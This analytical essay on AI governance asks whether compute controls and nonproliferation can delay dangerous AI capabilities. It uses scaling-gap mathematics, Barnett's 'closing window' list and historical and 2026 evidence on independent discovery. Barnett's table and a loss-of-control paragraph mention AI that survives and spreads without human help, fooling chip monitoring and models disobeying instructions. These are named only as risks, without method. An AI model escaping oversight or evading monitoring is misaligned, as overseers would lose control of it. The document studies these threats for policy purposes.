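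However, finding out what works takes more resources than knowing what to try. Epoch AI expects that developers short of compute will find it harder to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A company may therefore need an enormous budget to discover a method that others can copy for very little money. That helps followers, but limits on compute could also slow the discoveries they copy.

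Advocates of open science attribute more of AI's progress to broad participation. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, points out in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that universities and open collaborations produced many of the ideas behind modern AI, and that the internet's open protocols let people build whole industries without asking permission. He also thinks safety depends on openness, because outsiders find mistakes that insiders miss. He fears a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who may do advanced research. In 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that could quietly worsen its model's answers for users who seemed to be training competing systems, and reversed it after researchers objected.

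The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) makes the related political argument that activists need open-weight models to resist authoritarian governments.

Konwinski wants a publicly and privately funded research commons with frontier-scale compute, but he also writes that a new frontier model costs billions of dollars and that the largest clusters and many of the best researchers are now inside a few closed companies. In the follow-up essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker likewise blames the pursuit of scale for pushing universities aside and leading companies to stop publishing. Both criticize concentration that already exists. Their evidence is a reason to want a more open field, but it also makes the frontier look easier to govern through a few companies.

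### What has to be true

A government that persuades a leading company to keep a new training method secret will achieve little only if someone else would soon find the method anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor's own history of the field gives some reason to doubt that someone would. It describes researchers crowding around popular ideas and neglecting neural networks for decades. Several teams are therefore likely to find the next popular idea at about the same time, but an unfashionable one could stay with a single group for years.

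This argument also depends on progress coming in small steps. When each new method adds a little, a company that hides one gains only a small lead, but hiding a single insight worth years of ordinary progress would be very valuable.

The argument also depends on know-how spreading quickly through papers, open-weight models, distillation and staff who change jobs. But Narayanan and Kapoor see signs that AI companies are sharing less than they used to.

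### Can restrictions buy time for defence?

Even if all of that is true, defenders need time. Hospitals take years to replace old software, and laboratories that sell DNA have to agree on screening rules. Supporters of restriction reply that only a limit on dangerous capabilities can provide that time. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones. If the closed models were aligned, meaning that they reliably acted as people intended, and the open ones were dangerous, the post expects the closed AIs would have those six months to warn people, prepare for the danger and plan a response. But this six-month delay did not require a government order. It exists largely because the leading companies keep their weights private, and the post opposes an immediate ban on open weights.

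Kapoor and Narayanan agree that extra time can help, and they see some merit in testing models before release. But they object to relying on nonproliferation, which they think can gain a few months at most. That is very little time unless the defensive work is already under way. A government that relies on nonproliferation may neglect that work, and a single breakthrough in cheap training would then do more damage than if nonproliferation had never been tried.

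Saxe (2026) thinks in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that restrictions also weaken defenders directly, because attackers can already use open-weight models with the safety training removed, while defenders lose access to the best tools. Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before releasing it. This is persuasive for a large software company, but less so for the schools, hospitals and small agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about, which may have nobody able to use such a tool. The argument also applies poorly to biology, where helping someone design a pathogen doesn't produce a vaccine against it.

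*Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle position, in which developers release a model more openly as they demonstrate its safety, while governments invest in preparing society. Someone would still have to hold back models that weren't shown to be safe, and this would delay access only until another developer released an equally capable model.

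## The case that the lead is real but temporary

A third group of researchers thinks both sides are partly right. Only a few developers can afford to be the first to reach a new level of capability, but the cost of reaching that level then falls until many others can afford it too. Chokepoints could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but probably not prevent it.

### Access and performance

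*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a simple model of how a lead in AI can erode. A developer who spends i dollars on training gets a model with performance p = a(h(i)), where h converts dollars into computing operations and a converts operations into performance. Over time, h rises as chips get cheaper and a rises as algorithms improve, so reaching a given performance costs less. Training a system to classify images from ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

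Cheaper training has an access effect, because more developers can afford any given level of performance. It also has a performance effect, because each developer can get a better model for the same money. Suppose a model gains some dangerous capability once its performance passes a fixed level. The biggest spender reaches that level first. A medium-sized company reaches it a few years later, and eventually an academic group or an individual can too. But by then the biggest spender has also improved its own models and may have found further capabilities that nobody else has.

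The model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new chips and methods, and that developers can use only the AI models they train themselves. But the leaders have raised their spending much faster than others, kept many of their methods secret and in some cases designed their own chips, all of which lengthens their lead. The lead an AI model gives them ends as soon as its weights are published or stolen.

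The biggest spenders also might not always be first. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, needed about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, which came out the same year. A small laboratory could plausibly be the first to build a dangerous tool that is similarly specialised. A leading developer may also fail to notice what its own model can do until the public is already using it, when much of the warning time is gone.

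Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, discusses a similar idea, the "adaptation buffer", in The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that using these buffers well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to prevent the spread. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, also expect the spread of AI to become harder to control as the number of developers grows. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they want governments to prepare society for this. The leaders could help by using their better models for defence, though Pilz and colleagues think biology may be an exception.

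### The mathematics of a shrinking gap

The lead the biggest spenders keep depends on how much performance improves with extra compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a leader whose budget grows every year with a "meek" developer whose budget stays fixed, for instance at $1,000.

They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. With compute C, the loss of a well-designed model is roughly

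L(C) = A·C^(−α) + L₀

where A and α are constants and L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. Both developers start with compute C₀. Let s be the factor by which better chips and algorithms multiply everybody's effective compute each year, and g the extra factor from the leader's growing budget. After t years, the meek developer's loss exceeds the leader's by

ΔL(t) = A·(sᵗ·C₀)^(−α) − A·((s·g)ᵗ·C₀)^(−α)

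The invented values A = C₀ = 1, α = 0.15, s = 4 and g = 3 illustrate how the gap behaves. The losses below omit the floor because it cancels out of the gap.

| Years | Meek developer's loss | Leader's loss | Gap | Leader's compute ÷ meek developer's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 27 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.024 | 0.10 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.0006 | 0.015 | about 3.5 billion |

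The leader's advantage in compute triples every year, but its advantage in loss peaks early and then almost disappears. By year 20 the leader has billions of times more compute, but it has so little loss left to remove that the extra compute can't help much.

Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the time of the peak:

t = ln[ln(s·g) ÷ ln(s)] ÷ (α·ln g)

With the invented numbers, this is about 3.5 years. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that each year chips improve by a factor of 1.4, algorithms improve by a factor of 2.8, and the leader's spending grows by a factor of about 3.6. With their α of 0.155, the peak comes a little over three years after the meek budget was enough to train a leading model. But with an older estimate of the scaling law, which has an exponent of 0.057, the peak comes after about ten years, so the formula is a poor guide to dates.

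The meek developer can also fall further behind in years while the gap in loss shrinks. In the invented example, it reaches the leader's year-3 level in about year 5.4 and the leader's year-10 level in about year 18. The delay grows from a little over two years to almost eight, even though the difference in loss halves. A government that wants time to prepare cares about the delay, so the result is less discouraging for it than the paper's title suggests. Real followers are often less than a year behind, since they also raise their budgets and can learn from what others release.

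Gundlach and colleagues' evidence from real models is mixed. They compared the best model overall with the best one priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), and found that the difference in benchmark scores had shrunk quickly. When they instead compared models by size, a rough measure of training compute, the difference looked constant or growing. They are also unsure whether their theoretical model applies to newer training methods. It describes systems that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, which has a natural limit, whereas systems that learn by trial and error or from data they generate may keep acquiring new skills.

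### Meek and mighty metrics

Loss may not be what anyone cares about. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose authors include all three from the earlier paper, examines which other measures of performance behave the same way.

They consider any measure P(C) that is a smooth function of compute and never falls as compute rises. It is "meek" if, for every pair of growth factors b > a > 1 and every starting level C₀ > 0,

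P(bᵗ·C₀) − P(aᵗ·C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

If the difference between developers on a measure goes to zero, the one whose compute grows faster gets no lasting advantage on it. Otherwise, the measure is "mighty", and the leader's advantage may grow forever or settle at some constant.

Their first theorem is that every measure with an upper bound is meek. In the proof, both developers' compute grows without limit, so both scores rise towards the same least upper bound and the difference between them shrinks to zero. A test scored from 0 to 100% is therefore meek, however hard the questions are.

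For measures without an upper bound, the dividing line is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Such a measure is meek if and only if P(C) ÷ log log C goes to zero. (The theorem needs a technical condition, that the measure's rate of growth relative to log log C eventually only rises or only falls.)

The first logarithm turns the leader's bᵗ·C₀ into t·log b + log C₀, and the slower developer's aᵗ·C₀ into t·log a + log C₀. Over time, the ratio of the leader's number to the slower developer's approaches log b ÷ log a. The second logarithm turns that ratio into a difference, so the gap in log log C approaches the constant log(log b ÷ log a). With the invented numbers above, a = 4 and b = 12, that constant is about 0.58. If performance rises with log C instead, the leader's advantage grows by about 1.1 every year.

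log log C grows extraordinarily slowly. It is about 4.1 for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and squaring the compute to 10^52 would add only 0.7. A measure that rises without limit but even more slowly would hardly seem to be rising at all. In practice, then, it mostly comes down to whether the measure has a ceiling.

But the same skill can often be measured either way. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI. One checks the AI's work after each short step and wants every step to be right, while the other wants to hand over the longest possible job. Suppose each model's loss in the table is also its chance of failing at any one step. After 20 years the meek model gets 98.4% of steps right and the leader's gets 99.9%, a difference the first engineer might barely notice. The second engineer cares about how many steps a model can do in a row with a 50% chance of making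 no mistakes, which is about 44 for the meek model and 1,200 for the leader's.

Jayson Lynch, a co-author of both papers, told MIT Sloan that nobody should expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long. His claim holds for the first engineer but not the second. Even on measures where the gap eventually closes, it usually widens first and may take decades to close. The mathematics also assumes that a good share of new methods reaches everyone. Secrecy would slow the followers, although Fogelson and colleagues point out that the followers still eventually converge on meek measures as long as some shared progress continues.

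### Which kind of metric fits a dangerous capability?

The ability to help someone make a known pathogen seems to have a ceiling. Once a model can reliably get a novice through the difficult steps, a better model adds little danger. Restricting compute would delay small developers from training such a model, but under the theorem's assumptions they would eventually be able to. Designing new pathogens is different, because there is no obvious limit to how many someone could design or how hard they might be to treat.

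Cyberattacks are harder to classify because the result depends on the defender. Any attacker will eventually have a model good enough to hack a school that never updates its software. Chess against people is similar, in that the best programs are still improving, but a cheap phone has been good enough to beat the world champion for years.

When the defender keeps improving, by contrast, who has the best model matters a great deal and continues to matter over time. Suppose, to simplify, that each side's strength is the square root of its compute, and that the attacker's chance of success equals its share of their combined strength. If both start equal and the defender's compute triples each year relative to the attacker's, the attacker succeeds 37% of the time after one year and 6% after five. If the attacker had a leading model and the defender a cheap one, the odds would shift in the attacker's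 favor instead.

Fogelson and colleagues say that their definitions do not strictly cover such contests, because they describe one developer's performance at a time. Attack and defence may also need different skills, so a model better at finding flaws may not be better at fixing them. Still, the distinction is useful for policy. A government worried about novices with pathogens should expect control over compute to delay the threat. One that wants its hospitals to stay ahead of attackers could benefit from a lasting lead, but only if the hospitals get to use the leading models.

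Loss of control to AI systems can also look bounded or unbounded, depending on the measure. A test might measure how often a model disobeys its instructions, which can't exceed 100%. But if that rate halves every year while the damage from each incident triples, the expected harm grows by half every year. Every additional developer adds risk if one badly behaved system is enough for a catastrophe, but having many developers may help if well-behaved systems can protect people from the others.

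### The closing window

Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large leads a "governance window", in which regulators can concentrate on a few organisations and those organisations can work out safety procedures before everyone else has similar models. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is more pessimistic about how long governments have. In *The Closing Window*, he asks what would make it impossible for governments to restrain AI later if they came to think they should.

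Under the severe restraint he has in mind, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would let developers get around the ban. Rival states would inspect one another. People could keep using existing models that weren't dangerous.

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make such a system fail, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

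| Barnett's rating | Developments |
| --- | --- |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new approaches to AI, including more use of compute at inference; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of one; the release of AI that can survive and spread without human help |
| Difficult | Chips that governments have lost track of; new chip production that they can't track; training spread over many small sites; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes, such as a world with more rival powers |
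| Reversible | Ways to fool the monitoring of chips; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspections; weak enforcement |

These ratings are Barnett's judgement, and he gives no probabilities, but the pattern makes sense. Everything in the top row involves knowledge or software, while the problems with chips are in the lower two rows. The problems also make one another worse. For example, a hidden stock of chips that is too small to train a dangerous model today may be big enough after algorithms improve for a few more years.

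Barnett thinks governments need to act before a catastrophically dangerous model exists, because a finished model is much easier to run and hide than a training run. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers make many copies of the weights during training. Even if a company deleted them all, it would have no reliable way to prove this to a rival state. Pilz and colleagues want to use the critical period to prepare defences, but that period starts at about the point when Barnett thinks the best opportunity for restraint has passed. They are partly talking about different dangers. Society may be able to prepare for better phishing emails, but it is much less clear how it would prepare for an AI system that can build more dangerous successors.

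Barnett's immediate recommendations are milder than the system he wants to keep possible. He wants governments to find out where AI chips are, require new ones to report their location, fund research on monitoring, make companies disclose what their models can do, and start talks between the United States and China. He also wants them to discourage direct sales of chips to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. None of this would slow the improvement of algorithms, which he rates as almost impossible to reverse. At best, governments would know where the chips were and how capable the models had become when they had to decide.

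He argues that governments should act early because nobody knows where the points of no return are. This is reasonable, but it would have been equally reasonable five years ago and might still be in five years. A government can't use it to decide how much to spend or which freedoms to limit now.

### Objections to acting early

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith supports "building the brakes", by which he means giving governments the ability to slow AI down if they get stronger evidence that they need to. He works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself. He favours restraint but takes the objections to it seriously, and some of them apply even to building the brakes.

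Carlsmith is especially unsure how long any restraint could last. If the leader stopped while better algorithms kept halving the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, a secret project with 10% of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress might well be slower during a pause, because fewer people would be working on it and they would have less compute for experiments. Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could probably hold back AI development for at least a few years by controlling compute, but he doubts that it could do so for decades. He expects the first few years to be the most valuable for safety research anyway.

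To do much better, governments would have to stop people from working on algorithms in secret, including in other countries. Carlsmith finds the surveillance this would require much scarier than monitoring chips. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that even nuclear controls, which have a physical material to track, have taken an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

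Carlsmith's greatest concern is that restraint could concentrate power. Within one country, a regulator can approve a company's model without owning any AI, much as aviation regulators approve aircraft without building them. Rival states have no neutral regulator. If the United States had to show an international body how its next model worked, it would expect the details to reach China. States might avoid this by merging their projects or letting one dominant country enforce the rules, but either would put a great deal of power in one place. Barnett's advice on chip sales has a milder version of the same problem because it would make small developers more dependent on a few cloud companies.

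Restraint could also help authoritarian states catch up with democracies. Carlsmith thinks some people are too quick to conclude from this that each side will race whatever the other does. In his illustration, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country rushes to build superintelligence and gets there first, 60% if its rival gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush then has a reason to rush too. But if it expects the rival to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and winning might not be worth that. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects of the other, so inspections that show both sides what is happening could change the outcome. Inspections wouldn't help if one side thinks the risk is negligible.

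Finally, if safe superintelligence would save lives, delaying it would mean more deaths. Carlsmith discusses philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that, for people alive today, even a perfectly managed pause would be worthwhile for a few years at most, because people keep dying of other causes while they wait. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if superintelligence removed both risks, he calculates, another year of delay would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety researchers could easily achieve that each year for several years, but perhaps not for decades.

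## Would someone else have found it? Evidence on independent discovery

Critics of chokepoints expect that if a government stopped one AI company from pursuing an idea, another company would soon find it. Scholars have argued over similar claims for at least a century, mostly using the history of science and patents. New evidence came in 2026, when models from rival AI companies solved some of the same famous problems within hours or days of each other.

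### Why lists of examples can't give a rate

Historians call a discovery a multiple when two or more parties make it without learning it from each other. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, for example, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the social scientists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases, and in 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton found 261. Merton thought every scientific discovery was potentially a multiple. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes him calling a discovery with a single discoverer the "exception requiring distinctive explanation".

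In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), the legal scholar Mark Lemley argues that almost all significant inventions had two or more independent inventors at about the same time. The steamboat had at least eight developers, though Robert Fulton is the one people remember. Patent law, by contrast, rewards inventors partly on the theory that nobody else would have come up with their inventions.

Lemley gives several reasons to expect simultaneous invention. New demand reaches many inventors at once, as does a cheaper or better component, such as a battery. Most inventions are also small steps, so people who have taken the same earlier steps tend to reach the next one at around the same time. Finally, the laws of physics allow only certain designs to work. He also cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who thinks simultaneous invention depends on wide access to the same knowledge. When a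 few people guard that knowledge closely, few others can invent anything. By that reasoning, as AI companies publish less, duplicate discoveries should become rarer outside the leading labs.

Two critics, Howells and Katznelson, disputed this history. Lemley answered in *Lemley Responds* (2011) that the famous inventors made important but incremental contributions, often at about the same time as people who are now obscure. IPWatchdog (2011), a patent-law site, then published a rebuttal arguing that he had not shown that the cases in his historical sources involved actual inventions or were simultaneous. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an invention. Many people worked on steam engines in the 18th century, but by Lemley's own account Watt contributed one particular version. Similarly, many AI researchers might think of training a model by trial and error, while only one team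 has a recipe that works on a very large model.

Even a perfect list of multiples can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. According to the online magazine Heleo, Ogburn and Thomas wrote that further research could extend their list considerably, but a longer list would have the same problem. Historians also pay most attention to famous discoveries, which may have attracted more competitors than usual.

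Some apparent multiples are not independent either. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) represents papers as points in a mathematical space and looks for very close neighbours. Of 80 papers that the researchers labelled by hand, 64 belonged to a simultaneous discovery, but only 34 of those involved separate teams. In the other 30, the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers.

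### Estimates from whole populations of papers and patents

To estimate the rate of independent discovery, researchers have to start with all the discoveries in a field and count the duplicates. The economist Matt Clancy reviews the main attempts in *How common is independent discovery?*

In 1966, Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of these, 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If people were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. These figures rely on scientists' own judgement of whether a rival had found the same thing.

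Hill and Stein had much better data, from structural biology between 1999 and 2017. Researchers there work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit their results in a central database, usually before publication. This let Hill and Stein see when two teams had worked on the same or closely related proteins without knowing each other's results, which happened for 2.9% of proteins. The field is unusual, though, because everybody can see which proteins still need work, and it is harder to tell when two teams are looking for the same new idea.

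In evolutionary medicine, Painter and colleagues looked for new technical words that more than one paper introduced in the same year. Of the 3,488 new words that later papers used, 197 (5.6%) fit that description. This probably overestimates the rate of independent discovery, because one author could introduce a word in two papers. Clancy thinks 2–3% is more plausible.

Other methods give far lower figures. Bikard searched 29.3 million biomedical papers for pairs that later authors habitually cite together, and found 10,927. But his method can detect a pair only if both papers have enough citations and enough of the citing papers are available in full, so he would have missed many duplicates. Until 2013 the American patent office held special proceedings when two applicants claimed the same invention. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014, equivalent to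 about 0.02% of the successful applications from a similar period. The proceedings caught only duplicates that reached the patent office and led to a dispute.

These studies measure near-ties, but a government that stops a discovery needs to know how long someone else would take to make it. Clancy offers a rough conversion. Suppose a project takes a year and has a 2–3% chance of being beaten to publication. If the first team gives up and the annual chance stays the same, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published the idea 20 years later. Clancy notes that the annual chance could instead rise as related knowledge accumulates, or fall as researchers move on to other subjects.

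Clancy also estimates that other people reinvent at most about 8% of patented inventions over a later decade. Of 1.4 million American patents issued between 1999 and 2007, examiners later cited about 14% when rejecting another application as insufficiently new. Many applicants overcome such rejections by narrowing their claims, so Clancy uses other patent data to estimate that at most 57% of the rejections were fatal, which reduces the 14% to 8%. He doesn't put much weight on the result because it may include people who copied an invention and tried to patent a slight variation, and it leaves out people who found the earlier patent and gave up.

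Wars provide another test, because they stop researchers from learning about each other's work. During the First World War, scientists' citations to research from the other side fell by 85% from their prewar level. The titles of the two sides' papers also grew less alike each year. If most discoveries were inevitable, the two sides should have kept finding the same things. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subjects that Americans had barely worked on. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he got help from a Soviet colleague. But some knowledge still crossed the border in both periods, and researchers on each side may have preferred different questions.

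### Important ideas are different

Most papers and patents have little influence, so an average over all of them may not apply to breakthroughs. In structural biology, proteins that looked more important in advance attracted more teams. The most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

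Clancy suggests that important ideas might have a 10% annual chance of rediscovery, an illustrative figure that would leave only a 12% chance that nobody else found a given idea within 20 years. He expects ideas to be most dependent on a single discoverer when people recognise their importance only after the discovery.

Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, examined about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), using a Wikipedia list of historically important inventions. For 105 of them (55%), he found that somebody else had described a workable version or seriously tried to build one. In 72 cases (38%), at least two efforts succeeded or came close. The rates varied little between electrical, mechanical, chemical and other kinds of invention.

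Potter had to judge which efforts were similar enough and which were independent. He trusted historians when they called two efforts independent, and did not exclude inventors just because they had heard of a rival. His list also includes some inventions that people recognised as important only later, such as electrical induction. He takes this as weak evidence that such ideas are less fragile than Clancy fears, but he did not calculate a separate rate for them.

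For AI governance, the biggest limitation of Potter's count is that it sets no limit on the time between independent discoveries. It includes the transistor, which Julius Lilienfeld described in a 1926 patent and Bell Labs patented in 1948. An economist might reasonably conclude that somebody would have invented the transistor anyway, but a 22-year gap would be more than enough for a government that needed two years to prepare for a dangerous invention.

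### What did the second AI lab know?

An AI lab that matches a rival's result may have known nothing about it, known only that the rival had succeeded, or known how the rival did it. Potter gives the example of Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock, who both developed processes for hardening rubber. Hancock apparently began work only after he got a sample of Goodyear's rubber, so he might not have tried if Goodyear had never succeeded.

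Reasoning models are a similar case. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent one, on 12 September 2024. It said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward as the model tries to solve problems. It also showed that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more computation per answer. But OpenAI did not publish the details of its training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

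The Chinese lab DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November, and published the weights and method of DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. Another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, presented Kimi k1.5 on the same day. Both labs rewarded their models mainly for reaching correct answers. Some outside researchers had guessed that OpenAI used a separate model to grade each step of the reasoning, but neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot did this.

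DeepSeek published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024, so it did not get the basic idea from o1. DeepSeek and Moonshot may well have worked independently of each other, but both learned from OpenAI's o1 that a much larger effort would be worthwhile. The case suggests that rivals can reproduce a secret method in about four months once they know it works. It doesn't show how long they would have taken if OpenAI had kept o1 to itself.

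A rumour can prompt competitors to act, just as a product release can. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI had started work only a week earlier, after its researchers heard that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. Chief executive Sam Altman said the rumours concerned Anthropic's models, and that "We were curious if ours could do it too." OpenAI then used about 10,000 AI agents, at a cost of millions of dollars.

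It is less clear whether OpenAI also knew something about the method. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on closely related questions with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that rumours of their method had reached OpenAI. Altman said the two approaches appeared different. OpenAI said it had not looked at the pair's data, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Even by OpenAI's account, its search was not independent, because it chose the problem after hearing of a rival's success.

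### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The best candidate for truly independent discovery came the following month, on 26 October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of n on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that no method could avoid this kind of exponential growth.

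Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that each company's model found its algorithm on 16 October. Anthropic's did so without human input. Both companies' papers give the same running time, 2 raised to a power of order n·log log n ÷ √(log n). Voss's *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (2026) reports that the companies did not coordinate. Neither company announced anything before 26 October, so neither could have learned of the other's result from a publication.

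Still, two labs would be unlikely to make the same discovery on the same day if they had nothing in common. Suppose each of five labs would take two years on average to find an idea, with the same chance of finding it each day. After one lab finds it, the chance that another will find it within a day is about 1 in 180. It is more likely that both companies had recently built models capable of solving the problem and tried them on the same well-known questions.

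There is some evidence that someone else would have found it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, after giving its model about 4,000 to try. That was ten days before the discovery, so every rival could already see what such a model could do. The most famous problems were also obvious targets. Mathematician Terence Tao told the New York Times that the Millennium Prize problems act as "lighthouses" (reported in Smithsonian Magazine).

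The two companies' results overlapped again on 23 November, when Anthropic released a proof of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and OpenAI released one later the same day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought the techniques looked similar. A gap of a few hours would once have been strong evidence that two teams had worked independently. It is weaker evidence now, because OpenAI's results in October took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute each. But OpenAI's theorem was slightly weaker than Anthropic's, which would be odd if OpenAI had simply reworked Anthropic's paper. OpenAI may have had the proof ready and released it when Anthropic went first.

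Two teams can also be less independent than they look if both use the same model. In July 2026 a doctoral student at MIT and two cryptographers at the University of California produced proofs for the same cryptography problem, both with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Hall notes in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that the two teams used the model in different ways. Withdrawing the model might still have stopped both, while stopping one team would have left the other free to continue.

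The mathematical cases are good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic had models of similar ability, but weaker evidence about how quickly labs would rediscover each other's training methods. Mathematicians publish lists of open problems, and a model can often check whether its proof works. Nobody has a comparable list of the training methods that will matter in two years, and testing one can be expensive. Still, AI researchers know what they would like their models to do better, so they can probably recognise an important idea in advance better than most scientists can.

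### A simple model with five labs

A little arithmetic shows how much a government could gain by stopping one of several competing labs. Suppose n labs search for the same idea, each finds it at an average rate of λ times a year, and none learns anything from the others. The chance that nobody has found it after t years is

e^(−nλt)

and the average wait for the first discovery is 1 ÷ (nλ) years. With five labs and λ = 0.5, both invented for illustration, that is 1 ÷ 2.5, or 0.4 years. Four labs are then still searching, so the second discovery comes another 1 ÷ 2, or half a year, later on average.

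If a government stops one lab before the search begins, the average wait rises from 0.4 years to 0.5, a delay of about five weeks. The delay gets much longer as the government stops more labs.

| Labs still searching | Average wait for the first discovery | Delay compared with five labs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.40 years | none |
| 4 | 0.50 years | 5 weeks |
| 3 | 0.67 years | 14 weeks |
| 2 | 1 year | 7 months |
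| 1 | 2 years | 19 months |
| 0 | no discovery | indefinite |

The government would gain more by acting after a discovery, if it could. Persuading the first lab to keep its result secret would gain half a year on average, because that is how long the next lab takes. Stopping a lab in advance would gain a fifth as much, because that lab had only a one-in-five chance of being first.

But the lab has to hide the fact that it succeeded, as well as the idea itself. Suppose news of its success leaks and the other four labs quadruple their efforts, so that each finds the idea at a rate of 2 a year. The average gap before the second discovery then falls from six months to about six and a half weeks. OpenAI's competitors reacted to o1 in roughly this way, and OpenAI reacted even more strongly to the rumours about the Millennium Prize problems.

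The results depend heavily on λ. Clancy's figure of 10% a year for important ideas would mean an average wait of nine and a half years for a second discoverer, and his 2–3% for ordinary papers would mean a wait of decades. Assuming a wait of half a year is therefore very pessimistic by historical standards. It seems reasonable for an obvious next step that five rich companies are racing to take, but much less so for an idea that only one of them takes seriously.

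### Unequal labs and shared blind spots

The leading labs don't have equal resources. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI had about 28% of the five labs' total compute at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI had about 10%. If a lab's chance of success were proportional to its compute, and the combined rate were still 2.5 a year, stopping OpenAI would delay the first discovery by about eight weeks, and stopping SpaceXAI would delay it by a little over two. Stopping a lab with 60% of the total would delay it by seven months. A government's power over one company therefore matters more as that company's share of compute grows.

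Shared blind spots could matter more than compute for independent discovery. Researchers at the leading labs read the same papers, move between the same employers and tend to have similar opinions about what will work. If one lab would find an unfashionable idea at a rate of 0.5 a year and four others at a rate of 0.02 each, stopping the first lab would delay the discovery by almost eleven years on average, while stopping any one of the others would delay it by about three weeks. A government would have trouble using this difference, because it would have to know which lab had the important idea before anyone had shown that it worked.

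Labs may also be waiting for the same thing, such as a new generation of chips or a model good enough to help with research. Once it arrives, each lab might find the idea at a rate of 5 a year. The second discovery would then follow the first by about 18 days, and stopping one lab beforehand would delay the first discovery by less than four days. The Exponential Time Hypothesis seems to fit this pattern better than a search at a steady rate. If AI models do more of the research, and rival labs' models improve at about the same pace, more discoveries may come in clusters.

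If the five labs keep duplicating each other's work, that is a good reason not to restrict only one, but none of this evidence shows that restricting all five would be useless. A rule covering all five would also restrict the labs that would have duplicated a discovery, so its effect would depend on how quickly everyone else would make that discovery.

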